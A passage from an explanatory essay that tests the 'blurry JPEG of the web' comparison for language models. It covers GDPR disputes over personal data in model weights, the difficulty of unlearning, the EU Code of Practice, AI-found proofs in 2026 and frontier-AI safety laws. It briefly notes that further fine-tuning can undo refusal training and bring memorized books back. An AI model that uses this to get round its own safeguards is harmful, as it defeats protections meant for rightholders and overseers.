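| A company stores the model on its server | Data protection law doesn't apply to the storage | The company needs a legal basis for processing the data in the model |
| A person asks for access or erasure | The request covers inputs and outputs | The request can also cover data in the weights |
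| The developer trained the model unlawfully | Other companies can still use it lawfully | Other companies should check how the developer trained it, and the breach may count against them |
| An authority wants to correct the breach | It can act against the developer's training | It can order retraining or, if proportionate, erasure of the model |

If a model is anonymous, the board reaches much the same result as Hamburg. The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Both agree that the GDPR applies to personal data that users type in, so they disagree mainly about whether models store personal data.

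Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that checking whether someone else trained a model lawfully would take considerable effort, which gives companies that use other firms' models a reason to prefer the Hamburg view. The argument for the board's view is that a person would otherwise have no claim against a published model until it disclosed something. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether people are likely to use such a prompt in a given application. That test suits a company that controls its own chatbot, but someone who publishes weights can't predict how people will use them.

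Extending data protection rights to cover a model's weights wouldn't help everyone. When DeepSeek-V3 generated false birthdays for Adam Kalai, its weights probably held no date to erase. The board accepts that false details about a real person can be personal data, but in such a case it would be more useful to correct the answers or stop the system from guessing. Both authorities would let a person complain about the output.

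### Why deleting one item is hard

A company can erase a customer from a database by finding the right row. A model has no such row, because training doesn't give each passage a place of its own. Developers have a few options, and none of them is both cheap and reliable:

- **Retraining from scratch.** The developer removes the item from the training data and starts again. This eliminates the item's influence, but it can cost as much as the original training. The developer also has to find every copy. Microsoft's Phi 4 recited parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* because the quotations in it appeared elsewhere.
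- **Further training.** The developer adjusts the finished model to make the passage less likely. This costs much less, but the same weights also support other abilities, which may suffer. The passage may also be only hidden. Training Llama 3.1 405B to be a chatbot made books much harder to extract, yet fine-tuning on an unrelated novelist brought much of the text back.
- **Filtering.** A separate program blocks the passage before the user sees it. This leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

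Lemley and Cooper think it may be impossible to remove information completely from an existing model. The Hamburg authority says that nobody can adjust particular weights without risking damage to the whole model. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic changed one internal feature of Claude and the chatbot began to talk only about the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had deliberately turned the feature up. It shows that developers can find and alter some concepts, but not that they can delete a fact cleanly.

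According to the EDPB, an authority can order a company to erase part of a dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. But the authority should consider the seriousness of the breach, the risks to people, and the technical difficulty and expense of the measure. The board also suggests that companies let people report memorized data, along with the prompt that produced it, so that engineers can reproduce the problem and try a remedy. This would help someone who had found their address in a chatbot's answers, but not someone who only suspected that the model contained it.

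Open-weight models make deletion harder still. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting. The code isn't binding, but companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary by the museum network NEMO.

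Under its copyright chapter, developers commit to adopting a copyright policy, collecting only material they can lawfully access, avoiding piracy sites, respecting opt-outs, and giving rightholders a contact and a way to complain. These commitments apply whether or not a model's weights contain copies.

Earlier drafts of the code came closer to regulating the weights. The second draft included measures against "overfitting", or fitting the training examples too closely. In *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Taylor Wessing welcomed the removal of these measures. The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk that a model memorizes copyrighted training content", according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, but only where the model repeatedly produced infringing outputs as a result.

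The final Code drops the reference to memorization. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that developers must instead use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content in their outputs. The wording implies that models can reproduce such content, but it leaves open whether the weights are a copy and doesn't require anyone to remove a work from them. Any link between the Code and the compression comparison is therefore an inference.

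Focusing on outputs gives developers a clearer duty, since they can test outputs more easily than they can prove that the weights are free of protected text. Haviv and colleagues also recommend this focus. Rightholders benefit less, because a company can satisfy the Code with a good filter and still keep a memorized novel in its weights.

The Code also asks developers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* explains that developers of open-source models need only warn users in the model's documentation. A person who wants the model to reproduce a novel can ignore the warning. Training the model to refuse is a stronger safeguard because the refusals remain in the downloaded weights, though further training can undo much of that protection.

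## What does the comparison miss about advanced AI?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved things that nobody had written down, including one that most experts had believed was false. The comparison leads many readers to think a model can't do this, because a degraded copy of the web can only give back what people have already written, slightly worse. Chiang encourages this view when he ends his essay by asking what use a blurry JPEG is to someone who still has the original. The view was reasonable for many uses of ChatGPT in early 2023.

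### A shortcut that experts thought impossible

The puzzle that computer scientists call 3-SAT can be described with a panel of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be translated into this form. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid trying every setting, but the best ones known before 2026 still needed about 30% more steps for each added switch.

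In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a number c greater than 1 such that every method needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. Hundreds of papers relied on it to argue that other problems are hard too.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. Its model had found the proof on 16 October, according to a Chinese news report by Zhang (2026), and a day later the proof had been written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, with a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than 1.3ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ or any other fixed exponential rate. The method also counts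 how many settings work. An internal Claude model found the core of it, also on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

A lossy copy of the literature would have contained the hypothesis, the reasons for believing it and the papers that built on it. A request for a faster method should have produced the answer that there probably wasn't one. The refutation can't be a blurred version of an earlier one, because none existed.

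The result changes what computer scientists may assume, but the new method has no practical use so far. It doesn't help anyone design a chip faster, for example. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is far more than any computer could store.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

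A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. Any method for finding one has to look at all the links, so the best possible running time is proportional to their number, which is called linear time. A method that makes random choices already ran in linear time. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the best earlier method without random choices missed this by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Whether a method without random choices could run in linear time had been an open question for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

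On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that such an algorithm exists. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully checked the AI's argument and simplified it.

Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had earlier reduced the problem to counting comparisons between the weights of two links. If a fixed number of comparisons per link is always enough, their reduction gives a linear-time method. The new paper proved that it is. A follow-up showed that 944 comparisons per link are enough, and Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, lowered that to less than 5.824 by adapting one of the new paper's techniques. Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than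 1.641. Other researchers were able to analyze the technique and improve on it within about a week, which is good evidence that it was a real idea and not a garbled version of an old one.

### Why a predictor can do this and a JPEG cannot

A JPEG decoder can only return the picture that somebody encoded. The prediction claim concerns a model that gives good probabilities for text, including text nobody has written yet. A model can more easily predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof if it can work out what follows from the earlier lines. Training for prediction therefore also rewards learning the rules, as it did in the small networks that learned to add and could fill in sums missing from their tables.

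Proofs are an extreme case because a very long one can have a short description. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title is ironic, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of that famous conjecture. The Lean version has 17.4 million lines. But a short program could, in principle, print a proof of the same theorem. It would go through every possible text in order of length, run the checker on each one, and stop at the first that proves the theorem. The program needs only the axioms, the checker, the statement of the theorem and a few lines of instructions, so

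L(shortest proof) ≤ L(statement) + c

Here L is the length of the shortest description in bits, and c is the same for every theorem. A proof of any length contains almost no information beyond the statement and the axioms, whereas a model can recite a novel only by storing it. The amount of text the weights can hold therefore does not limit which theorems a system can prove.

The short program would take far too long to run. For a proof of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, it might have to try about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts. A language model shortens the search by making good guesses, and the number of attempts is calculated the same way as for extracting a memorized passage. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. It would write the proof about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. If a checker can confirm each of ten 100-token parts separately, each part takes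 about 38,000 attempts on average, and the whole proof about 380,000.

This simplified example assumes that the ten parts are given in advance, though finding them is often the hard part. It also assumes that only one wording is acceptable, though most theorems have many acceptable proofs. But it shows how a system can reach a text that it has never seen and would almost never write in a single attempt.

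### What defenders of the comparison can reply

Chiang was writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, and he named a condition under which the comparison would stop applying. That is a fair defense of his essay, but it doesn't cover people who apply the comparison to current models, as Reisner did in January 2026.

A better reply is that a model's discoveries don't come from its weights alone. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and a check in Lean to get its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt it, and Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. About 60 Claude agents then worked for a day and a half, ran 2,400 commands and found a partial result. On this view, the JPEG comparison still describes what a model learns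 from the web, but the discoveries come from searching and checking.

Search and checking matter, but they depend on good guesses. Claude used 14 million tokens for 3-SAT, about the length of 140 novels, which is enough to try only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. Developers also train models on checked solutions, so the weights no longer reflect only what people wrote on the web.

Defenders can also say that the models only combine known methods. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that he expects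 more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared on the same day, which suggests that many of the ideas they used were already in the literature, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 works.

Some specialists have seen AI do more than recombine existing methods. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, complained that the paper was nearly unreadable but also said that it invents a "completely new bizarre code", Aaronson reports on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. Even combining existing methods goes beyond the JPEG comparison, because two methods together can prove a theorem that neither can prove alone, while filling in a missing pixel gives something between its neighbors.

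The strongest reply is that models still memorize, and people sometimes mistake this for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

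Proof checkers don't prevent this kind of mistake, because they test whether a proof is valid, not whether it is original. A committee of physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross reviewed an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. They report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the proof passed their tests but did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

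Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well because it has exact rules and a computer can check the answer, whereas no program can confirm that a novel is good. The new results refute the general claim that a model can only return what people have written. They don't show that any particular output is original, or that Llama 3.1 70B hasn't memorized text from *Harry Potter*.

### Do safety laws depend on the comparison?

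If a model could only return a worse version of the web, it couldn't help anyone build a weapon that the web doesn't already explain. A lawmaker who believed this would see little need for rules about dangerous capabilities. Three laws now impose such rules on the developers of the most advanced models:

| Law | What triggers its duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
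| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Being a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The thresholds count all the operations used to train the model, where an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. None of the triggers depends on whether the weights contain anyone's text. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These include the size of the training dataset, which measures how much data went into the model rather than how much stayed there.

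Llama 3.1 70B shows how little a model's memorization has to do with whether it crosses a legal threshold for training computation. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token, so 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens give about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below both the European and the Californian thresholds, although the model can reproduce a whole novel. The same estimate puts Llama 3.1 405B at nearly 4 × 10²⁵, which would be above the European threshold even if the model had memorized nothing.

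A recital in the EU Act's discussion of systemic risk mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves". That concern is about a program spreading to other computers, not about training data.

California's law comes closest to the reasoning behind the JPEG comparison. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from information a model outputs if people can already get that information in substantially similar form from another source. A model that returned only a blurry version of the web would therefore rarely create such a risk by giving out information. But the exclusion applies to particular pieces of information, so it doesn't treat everything a model outputs as already public. The law also covers risks that don't depend on information, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The exclusion probably comes from an older argument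 about whether a chatbot gives a would-be attacker more information than a search engine does, and that argument doesn't depend on how models store text.

There is little direct evidence that the comparison influenced these laws. Matthijs Maas's *AI Is Like…* (2023), a literature review of AI metaphors in policy, lists 55 analogies and describes how such analogies can affect research, political agendas, legislation and court decisions. It makes a good case that the choice of analogy can matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of any one metaphor. It also appeared before all three laws were finished, so it can't show what influenced them.

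Members of Congress have mostly talked about AI copying in debates over copyright. In July 2025 Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing whose title referred to the AI industry's "mass ingestion" of copyrighted works. The hearing was about piracy, and whether a company copied books has no bearing on whether its model is weak or dangerous. Some lawmaker may have argued that AI is limited because it copies, but the conditions that trigger these laws don't reflect that argument.

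The comparison could also have an effect that is hard to see, because a legislator who thinks of AI as a poor copy of the web may not propose a law at all. It doesn't seem to explain one prominent failure, the veto of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. One reason Governor Gavin Newsom gave for vetoing it in September 2024 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That objection assumes that AI can be dangerous, which doesn't fit the idea of a harmless blurry copy.
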